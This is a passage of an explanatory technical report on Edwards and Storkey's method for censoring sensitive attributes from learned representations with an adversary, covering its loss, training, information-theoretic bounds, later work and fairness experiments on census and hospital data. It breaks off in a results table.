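# Censoring Representations with an Adversary: Edwards and Storkey's Method, Image Anonymisation and Later Work

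## What it means to censor a representation

People who hold data often want to use or share it without revealing one particular thing about it. A bank may want to score loan applicants without the score depending on their sex, and a hospital may want to give researchers X-rays without the notes that doctors wrote on them. One approach is to train a neural network to convert each record into a censored representation, a new form from which the hidden information is hard to predict. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) gives a general method for doing this. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the hidden information from the representation, and the first network learns from the adversary's successes what it still has to remove.

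### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the sensitive column, the obvious alternative to censoring a representation, tends to fail because other columns can reveal the same information. The Adult data set, an extract of US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, has a column for sex but also one for "relationship", whose values include husband and wife. Deleting only the sex column therefore hides very little. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, ran a statistical test for such proxies, and it flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. The relationship column also reveals marital status. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, a 2022 paper on attacks that infer hidden attributes, drops the column before its experiments because a one-line rule (married if husband or wife, otherwise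 single) would have made the attack trivial.

Deleting the relationship column as well does not remove every proxy for marital status. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a decision tree retrained on the Adult data without that column. The tree's predictions had only a weak association with marital status, but one part of the tree was still a fairly strong proxy. It combined age (31 or under), sex and capital losses (up to $1,882.50), none of which is about marriage.

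Columns that each reveal little about a person's group can reveal much more together. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is nearly useless, but a browsing history contains many. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the average of each clue differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the clues are normally distributed and independent within each group, the best guess from one clue is right 54 per cent of the time. With 100 clues it is right 84 per cent of the time, and with 400 about 98 per cent. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork and colleagues, 2011) calls this kind of information a "redundant encoding" and points out that it can have a discriminatory effect even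 if nobody has noticed it.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports mixed results from omitting the protected attribute in four public-policy settings. Omitting it somewhat reduced disparities in two settings, without removing them, and made no difference in a third (housing safety). In the fourth, the mental health of jail inmates, omitting race made the models somewhat less fair on average.

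Deletion also throws away useful information. In Californian census data from 2018, Sharma found that the lowest levels of schooling were a proxy for one racial category. Removing the education column lowered an income classifier's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner; guessing gives 0.5.) The loss from removing one column is small, but removing every column that carries any information about race would repeat it many times.

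### The parts of the method

In this report, X is the input, such as a census record or a photograph. Y is the target variable to be predicted, such as income. S is the sensitive variable to be hidden, such as sex. R is the representation computed from X, and may be a list of numbers or an altered image.

Edwards and Storkey use four neural networks. The encoder turns X into R, the decoder rebuilds X from R, the predictor estimates Y from R, and the adversary estimates S from R. The developer wants the decoder and the predictor to do well and the adversary to do badly, and balances these goals with a weighted sum of the three networks' errors.

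An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input X into a representation R, and a decoder, which reconstructs X from R. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original. Edwards and Storkey measure this by squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each original number and its reconstruction. If R has fewer numbers than X, the encoder cannot simply copy X and has to keep whatever helps most in reconstructing it.

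The predictor and the adversary both use log-loss as their error. Each outputs a probability, and log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the adversary gives "female" a probability of 90 per cent for a woman, its loss is 0.11. At 50 per cent the loss is 0.69, and at 1 per cent it is 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss far more than hesitant ones. If S splits the data evenly and R contains no information about it, the adversary does best by answering 50 per cent every time, and its average loss is 0.69. Good censoring raises the adversary's loss towards that figure.

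Training changes the networks in small steps. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error, and calculates for each parameter how quickly the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. These rates, or slopes, make up the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a little against its slope, which lowers the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Moving the parameters along their slopes would raise the error instead. Adversarial training uses both directions, changing the adversary's parameters to lower the adversary's error and the encoder's parameters to raise it.

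### Independence, leakage and utility

The ideal is for R and S to be statistically independent, meaning that every value of R is equally likely whatever the value of S:

P(R = r | S = 0) = P(R = r | S = 1) for every r.

Someone who sees R then knows no more about S than before. Equivalently, the mutual information between S and R is zero. Mutual information is I(S; R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R), where the entropy H measures uncertainty.

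Nothing computed from R alone can contain more information about S than R does, a result known as the data processing inequality. So if R is independent of S, the decisions of any classifier trained on R are also independent of S, whatever the task, as Barocas and colleagues explain. This no longer holds if the recipient can link R to other records about the same people.

Real representations fall short of the ideal, and leakage is how much better S can be predicted from R than without it. If 70 per cent of the people in a data set are men, always answering "man" is right 70 per cent of the time, so if a classifier using R is right 85 per cent of the time, the leakage is 15 percentage points. This figure depends on the classifier. One trained after the encoder is fixed may give a higher estimate than the adversary used in training, so any measured leakage is best read as a lower bound.

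An average measure of leakage can also hide a severe leak that affects few people. In one of Sharma's synthetic tests, 1 per cent of records had a certain value, and about 92 per cent of those records belonged to a group that made up 20 per cent of the whole. Yet the AUC for predicting membership from that feature was 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Utility is how well R still serves its purpose. The definition has to include it because an encoder that outputs the same number for everybody makes R independent of S but useless. Utility and independence usually conflict. If a larger share of men than women in the data earn over $50,000, for example, a perfect prediction of who earns over $50,000 also gives information about sex. Better training can reduce avoidable losses of utility, but no representation can be fully independent of S and also support perfect prediction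 of a Y that depends on S.

### Three aims that share the method

A developer might censor a representation to make decisions fair. In this case S is an attribute such as sex or race, Y is the outcome to predict, and the usual test is statistical parity, which requires a classifier to give the positive decision at the same rate in every group. Parity applies only to the final decisions, so they could satisfy it even if R revealed a good deal about S, as long as the final classifier didn't use that information. Censoring R is still useful because others can reuse the representation. Edwards and Storkey suggest that one party could make the representation fair and another could build the most accurate model on top of it. The earlier "learned fair representations" method also has this advantage.

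Whether parity is the right notion of fairness is a separate and contested question. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects applicants carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies parity, but it will hire more unqualified people from the second group, whose members will then appear to perform worse.

Privacy sets a stricter requirement for a representation. The holder gives R to a third party who must not be able to work out S, even if that party is curious or hostile and can train any classifier it likes. A trace of S counts as a failure even if no sensible loan decision would use it, so leakage should be measured by how accurately the best classifier anyone could later build can predict S from R.

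When the aim is to anonymise an image, R is itself an image for people to look at, utility means closeness to the original, and no Y is needed. Edwards and Storkey's examples include licence plates in photographs and doctors' annotations on X-rays, and their experiment removes surnames printed over faces. "Anonymised" has a narrow sense here. S records whether the picture contains text, so the adversary only has to tell pictures with text from pictures without it, and never has to read the name. The face remains, so anyone who knows the person can still recognise them.

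None of these is differential privacy, the best-known formal standard in the field. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that releases something computed from a whole data set. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O).

With ε = 0.1, including or omitting any one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. This limits what any attacker can learn from the release about an individual's record, but it does not stop people from learning general patterns. A differentially private study could still report that husbands are men, and a reader could use that to infer a neighbour's sex. Censoring tries to prevent this sort of inference for one chosen attribute, but it offers no comparable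 guarantee. The evidence that it worked is that particular classifiers failed to predict the attribute. Edwards and Storkey defend this weaker notion by arguing that strict privacy is not always necessary, and that relaxing it means less distortion and more accurate analysis.

### Where the idea came from

Edwards and Storkey trace adversarial learning to a technical report that Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote at the University of Colorado in 1991, later published in a journal as *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992). He wanted a network to encode its input in units that are independent of one another. Each unit has its own predictor, a small network that estimates the unit's value from all the other units. Training alternates between improving the predictors and, with the predictors fixed, changing the units to make them harder to predict. An optional autoencoder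 term helps the code preserve information about the input.

Schmidhuber's method has no outside sensitive variable, since each unit in effect serves as S for the others. Schmidhuber observed that a linear predictor can miss some relationships between units. For example, if the third unit is 1 exactly when the first two differ, a linear predictor cannot detect this, so training does not push the code to remove it. Censoring has the same limit, because training can remove only the dependence on S that the adversary can detect.

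Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, popularised training two networks against each other. A generator produces artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates whether a given sample is real or generated. Training rewards the generator for samples that the discriminator gets wrong. In Edwards and Storkey's terms, R is the mixture of real and generated samples, and S records whether each sample is real or generated. The history is disputed. In *Unsupervised Minimax*, Schmidhuber (2019) presents these networks as a special case of his 1990 work on artificial curiosity. He also rejects a published claim that predictability minimisation was not a true minimax game, in which one side maximises the same quantity that the other minimises. The 1992 paper supports him on the second point. It describes several variants, and in the one he preferred and used for the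 reported experiments, the code units maximise the same error that the predictors minimise.

The direct inspiration for Edwards and Storkey was Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their problem was domain adaptation: a developer has labelled examples from one source, say reviews of films, and wants a classifier that also works on unlabelled examples from another, say reviews of books. Theory suggested using features from which nobody could tell the two sources apart. So they attached two classifiers to a shared feature extractor, one for the label and one for the domain, and updated the extractor's parameters θ by

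θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ),

where L_label and L_domain are the two classifiers' losses, μ is the step size and λ sets how much weight hiding the domain receives. The minus sign inside the bracket does the adversarial work. In practice a "gradient reversal layer" supplies it, passing the features forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by −1 on the way back.

In a toy experiment, the labelled data formed two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, and the unlabelled data had the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the original crescents but misclassified some of the rotated points. The adversarial version, with the same architecture, classified both sets perfectly.

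Ganin and colleagues hid the domain to improve accuracy on new data, so a remaining trace of it would do no harm if the predicted labels were correct. Edwards and Storkey replaced the domain with a sensitive variable, and hiding that variable was a goal in itself. They also added a decoder so that the method could work without a Y to predict, as it must when the output is a photograph. "Censoring Representations with an Adversary" appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2016.

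## The Edwards and Storkey objective and how it is trained

Edwards and Storkey use the weighted sum L = αC + βD + γE as their loss. Training adjusts the parameters of the encoder, decoder and predictor to lower L, and those of the adversary to raise it.

### The loss and its terms

C is the cost of reconstruction. Writing g for the decoder and ‖·‖² for a sum of squared differences,

C = average of ‖X − g(R)‖².

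D measures how well the adversary predicts S. If q is the probability that the adversary gives to S = 1 after seeing R, then

D = average of [S log q + (1 − S) log(1 − q)].

This is the adversary's log-loss with the sign reversed. It rises from about −0.69 for pure guessing towards 0 as the adversary gets better, so a high D means that S is easy to predict. (The formula printed in the paper has the two probabilities the wrong way round, but the paper describes D as the negative of the standard log-loss, which is the version given here.) E is the predictor's ordinary log-loss. If p is the probability that the predictor gives to Y = 1,

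E = −average of [Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)].

The developer chooses the non-negative weights α, β and γ. Values that work on one data set may not suit another, partly because C sums errors over every column or pixel of X and so grows with the size of the input, while D and E do not.

Setting γ to zero removes the predictor, which makes sense when there is no Y, as in removing text from a photograph. Setting α to zero removes the decoder, which is reasonable if nobody will reuse R for another task. Edwards and Storkey note that a developer may also want to keep α above zero to produce a fair version of the original record that people can still read, for example where regulators require interpretable models. Since Y appears only in E, examples without a label can still help train the rest of the model.

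Later work shows more clearly what a reusable representation loses without the decoder. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) used the same four networks with a different loss for the adversary. They wanted a representation of patients' records that would serve ten prediction tasks held back from training, each about insurance claims for a particular medical condition. They kept the reconstruction term because, without it, the adversary would remove any information irrelevant to the original label. They got better results with the predictor's weight set to zero.

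Write θ for all the parameters of the encoder, decoder and predictor, and φ for those of the adversary. The problem is then

min over θ of max over φ of L(θ, φ).

The order of the min and max matters because each encoder must be evaluated against the adversary that does best against it. Against a frozen adversary, an encoder could lower D by making the adversary confidently wrong. Suppose the adversary always gives the right answer a probability of only 10 per cent. Its log-loss is 2.30, compared with 0.69 if it always answered 50 per cent, so the encoder scores well on D. But reversing the adversary's answers gives a classifier that is always right. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, point out that such confident errors still mean that R separates the groups. In the min-max problem the adversary can reverse its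 answers, so the encoder gains nothing by making it confidently wrong.

If α and γ are both zero, the encoder can solve the problem trivially by giving every input the same R. Positive weights on C or E penalise this solution but don't rule it out. Pittaluga and colleagues often saw it when they trained encoders for photographs against large classifiers. Layers in the encoder saturated, meaning their outputs stuck at an extreme where the gradient is almost zero, and the encoder stopped learning.

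### Training in turns

Solving the min-max problem exactly would mean training the adversary to its best possible state after every small change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey consider this unrealistic. Their Algorithm 1 takes single steps instead, in the manner of generative adversarial networks:

1. Draw a small batch of examples, with their values of S and, if there is a prediction task, Y.
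2. Compute R with the encoder, pass R to the other networks, and calculate L.
3. Decide which side to update.
4. If it is the turn of the encoder, decoder and predictor, hold φ fixed and set θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ.
5. If it is the adversary's turn, hold θ fixed and set φ ← φ + η ∂L/∂φ.
6. Return to step 1 with a new batch.

Here η is the step size. The printed algorithm swaps θ and φ on the left of the two arrows, so each side's parameters would receive the other side's update. It also uses α for the step size, although α is already the weight on reconstruction. The updates above correct both slips and match Madras and colleagues' description of the same alternation.

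The networks receive gradients from different terms of the objective. C and E do not depend on φ, so the adversary's step is ηβ ∂D/∂φ. The decoder is trained only by C and the predictor only by E. Only the encoder receives gradients from all three terms, so any trade-off between hiding S and keeping the other information must be made in its parameters.

Ganin and colleagues used their gradient reversal layer to update the whole model in one pass. Alternating updates between the encoder and the adversary is slightly more cumbersome, but it lets the developer slow one side's training when the other falls behind. Edwards and Storkey describe this balance as the key issue in training, because the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative gradients if it is too poor.

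The adversary's last step converts a raw score a into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) that S = 1. For an example with S = 1, the slope of log q with respect to a is 1 − q. This slope is 0.01 when q is 99 per cent and 0.5 when q is 50 per cent, so the encoder receives a signal fifty times weaker from the adversary that has learned more about S. When the adversary has barely begun to learn, the slope is large, but the signal pushes the encoder away from whatever the adversary's random starting parameters happen to respond to, which may have nothing to do with S.

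Edwards and Storkey found strict alternation a useful default. They also tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy was above a threshold, say 90 per cent, and skipping the update to the encoder, decoder and predictor when it was below, say, 60 per cent. This sometimes improved the results, though they say it needs more investigation. The thresholds would need adjusting for unequal groups. If 70 per cent of the people in the data are men, an adversary that always predicts "man" is 70 per cent accurate, so the lower threshold never takes effect. With equal groups, the adversary's accuracy could fall below 60 per cent and never recover, in which case the encoder, decoder and predictor would all stop training.

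Edwards and Storkey give no guarantee that training converges, and they end their paper by asking for theory, or at least rules of thumb, to make it more stable. Even very simple games can fail to converge. In the game L = θφ, where θ and φ are single numbers, the solution is θ = φ = 0, but alternating small steps from any other starting point make the pair circle the solution without getting closer.

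A solution of the min-max problem need not be a point where the updates stop. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves this with a function whose slopes are 0.2y in x and 0.2x + sin y in y. One such function is 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π, where x is chosen to minimise and y to maximise. At x = 0 the maximum over y is 1, reached at y = π and y = −π. The maximum is higher at any other x, so x = 0 is the best choice for the minimiser. Yet at (0, π) the slope in x is about 0.63, so a gradient step would move x away from the solution. This happens because two values of y are equally good for the maximiser, and the gradient takes account of only one of them.

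The same paper gives conditions under which a global solution is also a local one. For each fixed choice by the minimiser, every local maximum must be a global maximum, and the function must curve downwards in every direction from that maximum. Adversaries like Edwards and Storkey's do not normally satisfy the second condition. Their hidden units output the larger of zero and their input, so doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The function is therefore flat in some directions around its maxima.

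Later theory is stronger but has not removed this obstacle. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) proves convergence to true local solutions, whereas earlier guarantees also allowed convergence to points that met only some of the necessary conditions. Its global result requires at least one suitably well-behaved solution to exist and every stationary point to be nondegenerate, which roughly means not flat in any direction. The result does not seem to cover networks that can be rescaled in this way.

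### What the best adversary measures

Suppose, all the same, that the adversary is the best possible one for the current encoder. D then has an exact meaning in terms of mutual information. Consider all the people who share one value r of the representation, and let s be the true proportion of them with S = 1. If the adversary answers q for this value, its average contribution to D is

s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q).

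The slope of this in q is s/q − (1 − s)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = s. So the best adversary reports the true proportion for every r, and

max D = average over R of [s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s)] = −H(S | R).

H(S | R) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, after seeing R. Mutual information can also be written as I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S | R), and so

max D = I(R; S) − H(S).

H(S) depends only on how common each group is in the data, so the encoder cannot change it. Lowering the best adversary's D is therefore the same as lowering the mutual information between R and S. Pittaluga and colleagues derive the same identity for a private attribute with any number of classes.

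The argument also applies to the predictor, because the best predictor has a log-loss of H(Y | R) = H(Y) − I(R; Y). With every network at its best, the loss becomes

L = αC + β[I(R; S) − H(S)] + γ[H(Y) − I(R; Y)].

When R is constant, I(R; Y) and I(R; S) are both zero. If α is also zero, an encoder improves on this constant solution only when γ I(R; Y) is greater than β I(R; S). Suppose the only useful clue carries 0.05 units of information about income and 0.01 about sex. The encoder should keep it if β is less than five times γ, and discard it if β is larger. A developer who sets β too high can therefore get a useless representation even if the training works correctly.

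### From the adversary to discrimination

Mutual information is a natural measure for privacy, but a lender or regulator is more likely to ask how differently a classifier treats two groups. Edwards and Storkey define discrimination as the absolute difference between the proportions of the two groups that receive the positive decision. Statistical parity means this difference is zero. They connect discrimination to the adversary through the H-divergence, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) used in *A theory of learning from different domains* to study classifiers trained on one kind of data and applied to another.

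Let H be a class of classifiers, such as all networks of a certain shape, and let R₀ and R₁ be the representations of people with S = 0 and S = 1. (This H is unrelated to the entropy H(S).) The H-divergence is

d(R₀, R₁) = 2 × the largest value of |P(h(R₀) = 1) − P(h(R₁) = 1)| over all h in H.

It runs from 0, when no classifier in the class flags one group more often than the other, to 2, when some classifier flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If the differences have no largest value, the definition uses the limit they approach. Ben-David and colleagues restrict the measure to a class H because the unrestricted version cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary data and counts differences that no classifier under consideration could use.

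The bound follows almost at once. Take any classifier η in H that makes decisions from R, and suppose it gives the positive decision to a proportion a₀ of one group and a₁ of the other. Its discrimination is |a₀ − a₁|. Since η is one of the classifiers in H, the largest difference achieved in H is at least this big, and that largest difference is half the divergence. Hence

discrimination ≤ ½ d(R₀, R₁).

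Suppose the best adversary in H flags 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other. The difference is 0.15, so the divergence is 0.30, and no classifier in H can have a discrimination above 0.15. A lender who used one of these classifiers on R could approve 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, but not 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women.

The divergence can also be calculated from the adversary's errors. If ε is the average of its error rates in the two groups, the divergence is 2(1 − 2ε), provided that H contains the reverse of each of its classifiers. In the example, the adversary misses 40 per cent of the first group and wrongly flags 45 per cent of the second, so ε is 0.425 and the divergence is again 0.30. Its accuracy, averaged over the groups, is 57.5 per cent, which is close to chance but still allows a gap of 15 percentage points. The 60 per cent threshold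 in the training rule corresponds to a gap of 20 points.

The leak looks even smaller when measured by log-loss. Suppose the groups are the same size and this flag is all the information R contains about S. The best adversary's log-loss is then 0.682, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing, and the mutual information is 0.011. For equal groups, Pinsker's inequality implies that discrimination is at most √(2 I(R; S)), which is again 0.15 here. Guaranteeing discrimination of at most 0.01 with this bound would require mutual information of at most 0.00005, a difference in log-loss that few training curves would show.

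The proof concerns whichever people R₀ and R₁ describe. If they are a sample, the bound covers the sample and not the wider population. Ben-David and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true divergence exceeds the one measured on samples of m people per group by no more than

4 √[(v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Edwards and Storkey quote this result without the factor of 4, which makes a considerable difference. For linear classifiers on a representation of 30 numbers, v is 31. With 10,000 people in each group and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.71, or 0.35 in terms of discrimination. Leaving out the 4 would make it 0.18 and 0.09. With v = 1,000 the allowance is about 4, twice the largest value a divergence can take, so for networks of any size the formula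 says nothing useful. It is a worst-case result, and the real sampling error is probably much smaller.

### What a trained adversary leaves out

Both the identity and the bound assume the best adversary. A real adversary is a particular network trained for a particular amount of time, and it may not be the best one, which undermines the guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. The divergence calculated from a trained adversary is therefore only a lower bound on the true divergence. Discrimination is at most half the true divergence, but it can be more than half the calculated one. For example, if the trained adversary flags 51 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, half its divergence is 0.01. A better adversary might flag 60 and 45 per cent, and a lender's classifier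 could then discriminate by 0.15.

The mutual information has the same problem, and here the size of the gap is known. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, prove that

I(R; S) − [D + H(S)] = average over R of KL(true probabilities of S ‖ adversary's probabilities).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So D + H(S) underestimates the information in R by exactly the amount that the adversary has failed to learn, and calculating that amount requires knowing the true probabilities.

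A linear adversary can miss relationships of the kind Schmidhuber described, and the gap can then be as large as the whole of the information. Suppose R consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and S is 1 exactly when they are equal. If the adversary is a logistic regression, it adds up the two numbers with weights and converts the sum into a probability. It minimises log-loss by giving both numbers a weight of zero and predicting 50 per cent every time. D + H(S) is then zero, as if R contained nothing about S, although a network with one hidden layer could predict S perfectly. A linear rule that flags only the cases where both numbers are +1 would catch half of one group and none of the other, a divergence of 1, but training on log-loss does not produce this rule. Edwards and Storkey's adversaries for the fairness task had hidden layers and could learn this pattern,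 given enough training, but they might miss a more complicated one.

Chen and colleagues looked for such gaps in recordings from motion sensors carried by 24 people. They applied six adversarially trained methods to hide each person's gender and identity while preserving information about their activity, and then trained new classifiers on the protected data. They scored classifiers on a scale where 0 matches guessing and 100 matches the accuracy possible on the original data. For gender, the adversaries used in training scored between 0 and 18, while the new classifiers scored between 56 and 66. With one method, the adversary scored 0.2 and the new classifier 65.7. None of the six methods is Edwards and Storkey's, but the weakness comes from the joint training that all of them share with it.

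A different mismatch arises when the groups are unequal in size, because log-loss weights every person equally and discrimination weights every group equally. Suppose a minority makes up 10 per cent of the data, and R contains a flag that is present for 60 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the majority. Only 40 per cent of the people with the flag belong to the minority. An adversary with correct probabilities will therefore never give anyone more than a 50 per cent chance of being in the minority. If its probabilities are turned into yes-or-no guesses, the guess will be "majority" for everyone, with no difference between the groups, though a lender who used the flag would discriminate by 0.50. The probabilities do reveal the leak, so the fault lies more in how the adversary's accuracy is interpreted than in D itself.

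Madras and colleagues object that log-loss can misdirect the adversary on unbalanced data. They instead add up the average absolute error in each of the two groups, which matches discrimination more closely. On the Adult census data, their version kept more accuracy than log-loss at low levels of discrimination. Elsewhere the advantage was uneven, which they attribute to unstable training. They too prove that the adversary's score bounds the discrimination of any later classifier, provided the adversary is the best possible.

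One way to close the gap is to simplify R until the best adversary can be worked out directly. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The best adversary then guesses, for each cell, whichever group is more likely to land there. Suppose 50, 30 and 20 per cent of one group fall into three cells, and 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the other. No classifier that uses only the cell can discriminate by more than 0.10. *FARE* adds confidence intervals to allow for sampling, which gives a certificate that holds for every later classifier, including one designed to discriminate. However, R can take only a few values, which may be acceptable for a loan application but would be far too few for a photograph.

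*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a more flexible encoder and changes the test. The method fixes the encoder, trains a separate adversary on the same part of the data, and measures the difference between groups on another part. If the upper confidence limit on that difference exceeds the level the user has chosen, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a representation. The confidence limit accounts for sampling error, and fixing the encoder gives the adversary a stable target. But the proof still assumes an optimal adversary, which Luo and colleagues approximate with ordinary gradient training. They found that theoretical bounds that avoid this assumption were too loose to leave a useful representation.

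## The fairness experiment on income and hospital records

Edwards and Storkey tested experimentally whether their method makes decisions fairer, rather than relying on the divergence bound. They trained it to predict income from census records and readmission from hospital records, and measured how accurate the predictions were and how much they differed between two groups.

### One score for accuracy and discrimination

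Edwards and Storkey combine accuracy and discrimination, the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, in a single score:

score = accuracy − t × discrimination.

The number t sets how much discrimination lowers a classifier's score. At t = 0 the score is the accuracy alone, and at t = 3 each percentage point of discrimination cancels three points of accuracy. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.84 and a discrimination of 0.10 scores 0.84 at t = 0, 0.74 at t = 1 and 0.54 at t = 3.

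About three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn less than $50,000. A classifier that predicts a low income for everybody therefore has an accuracy of about 0.75 and no discrimination, so it scores about 0.75 at every t. A trained model that scores lower at some value of t is not worth using at that value.

### The baseline: fair clusters

The method to beat came from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. It describes each person by how close they are to a small number of prototypes, which are artificial records that act as the centres of clusters. If there are K prototypes v₁ to v_K, a person with record x belongs to prototype k with probability

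M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where d is a weighted squared distance. The K probabilities are the representation R. Each prototype also has a number w_k between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability that Y = 1 is Σ_k M_k(x) w_k.

Training adjusts the prototypes and the w_k to lower a weighted sum of three terms. Two of them, reconstruction error and prediction error, have counterparts in Edwards and Storkey's loss. The third takes the place of the adversary:

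L_z = Σ_k |average of M_k in one group − average of M_k in the other|.

If L_z is zero, both groups have the same average prediction, because it is a weighted sum of averages that are equal across the groups. On the Adult data, Zemel and colleagues reduced the largest difference for any prototype to 0.0027. They also took a representation trained to predict income and used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7 per cent lower than with a linear predictor on the original records, and discrimination was more than 97 per cent lower.

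But L_z compares only averages. Suppose everyone in one group belongs to a "high income" prototype with probability 0.4, while in the other group 40 per cent of people belong to it with probability close to 1 and the rest with probability close to 0. Both groups average about 0.4, so L_z is about zero. However, a lender who approves everyone with a probability above 0.5 would approve nobody in the first group and 40 per cent of the second. An adversary with a hidden layer could easily tell the groups apart, so training against it would push the encoder to remove the difference.

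### Design

The Adult data cover 45,222 people, with 102 attributes each. Edwards and Storkey used about 35,000 for training and about 5,000 each for validation and testing, with gender as S. The Diabetes data contain about 100,000 US hospital records with 235 attributes, and Y is whether the patient returned to hospital. They used about 80,000 records for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. S was race, recorded only as Caucasian or not, so the experiment could not detect unequal treatment among the other racial groups.

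They split each data set at random five times. On every split they trained each method 100 times, with randomly drawn settings:

| Setting | Adversarial method | Fair clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the representation | 1 to 100 units | 5 to 50 clusters |
| Encoder | 1 to 3 layers | distances to prototypes |
| Adversary | 1 to 3 hidden layers | none |
| Weight on reconstruction (α) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
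| Weight on hiding S (β) | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 |
| Weight on predicting Y (γ) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The adversarial method's predictor was a logistic regression on R. For each t between 0 and 3, Edwards and Storkey picked each method's best-scoring model on the validation data and scored it on the test data. Both methods used the same five splits, which gave five paired differences in score, and Edwards and Storkey calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for their mean. They drew settings at random, instead of searching for the best score, so that they could use the same 100 models for every t.

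### Results

The adversarial method scored higher on average at every t on both data sets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes. The cluster method was also harder to train. It was sensitive to its settings and starting values and often got stuck, though 100 attempts were enough to find good models.

It is less clear how much of this advantage came from the adversary. Discrimination does not count at t = 0, so a higher score there only means that the neural network predicted Y better than the clusters did. Some of the lead at other values of t probably has the same cause. The experiment lacked a useful control, which would have kept the same encoder and predictor but replaced the adversary with a simple penalty on discrimination. The confidence intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow, because the five splits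 reuse the same records and are not independent.

Edwards and Storkey also plotted discrimination on Adult against β/(β + γ), the share of the weight placed on hiding S rather than predicting Y. Discrimination fell roughly in a straight line as this share rose, then levelled off. The random search tried more settings with strong censoring than with weak censoring, because it drew β from 0 to 50 and γ from 0 to 10. Half of the settings have a share above 0.83.

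All these scores describe the predictor trained alongside the encoder. They do not show what a later classifier could recover from R.

### The errors that statistical parity forces

The main objection to giving both groups the same rate of positive decisions is that a classifier has to make mistakes to do so if the groups differ in how often Y = 1. Zemel and colleagues raised this problem in 2013, using the example of predicting who will succeed at university when one population is much more likely to succeed than another. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how many mistakes equal rates require.

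Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates, meaning the true proportions of the two groups with Y = 1, and let e₀ and e₁ be a classifier's error rates in each group. If the classifier satisfies statistical parity, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

To prove this, suppose the classifier gives the positive decision to a proportion p of each group. In the first group, p − b₀ equals the proportion of false positives minus the proportion of false negatives. The error rate e₀ is the sum of those two proportions, so it is at least |p − b₀|. In the same way, e₁ is at least |p − b₁|. Since |p − b₀| and |p − b₁| add up to at least |b₀ − b₁|, so do e₀ and e₁. If parity holds only approximately, this lower bound becomes |b₀ − b₁| minus the discrimination.

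In Adult, 31.0 per cent of the men and 11.3 per cent of the women earn over $50,000, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. Under parity, at least one sex must therefore have an error rate of 9.85 per cent or more. The overall error can be lower because men make up 67.3 per cent of the data. It is lowest, at 6.4 per cent, when the classifier labels every man correctly and predicts a high income for 31 per cent of women too. All the errors are then for women, 19.7 per cent of whom get a wrong prediction.

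Zhao and Gordon also trained classifiers on Adult, using an adversary attached to the last hidden layer and no decoder. The last column below gives Edwards and Storkey's score, with t = 1, computed from Zhao and Gordon's results.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | e₀ + e₁ | Discrimination | Score at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.654 |
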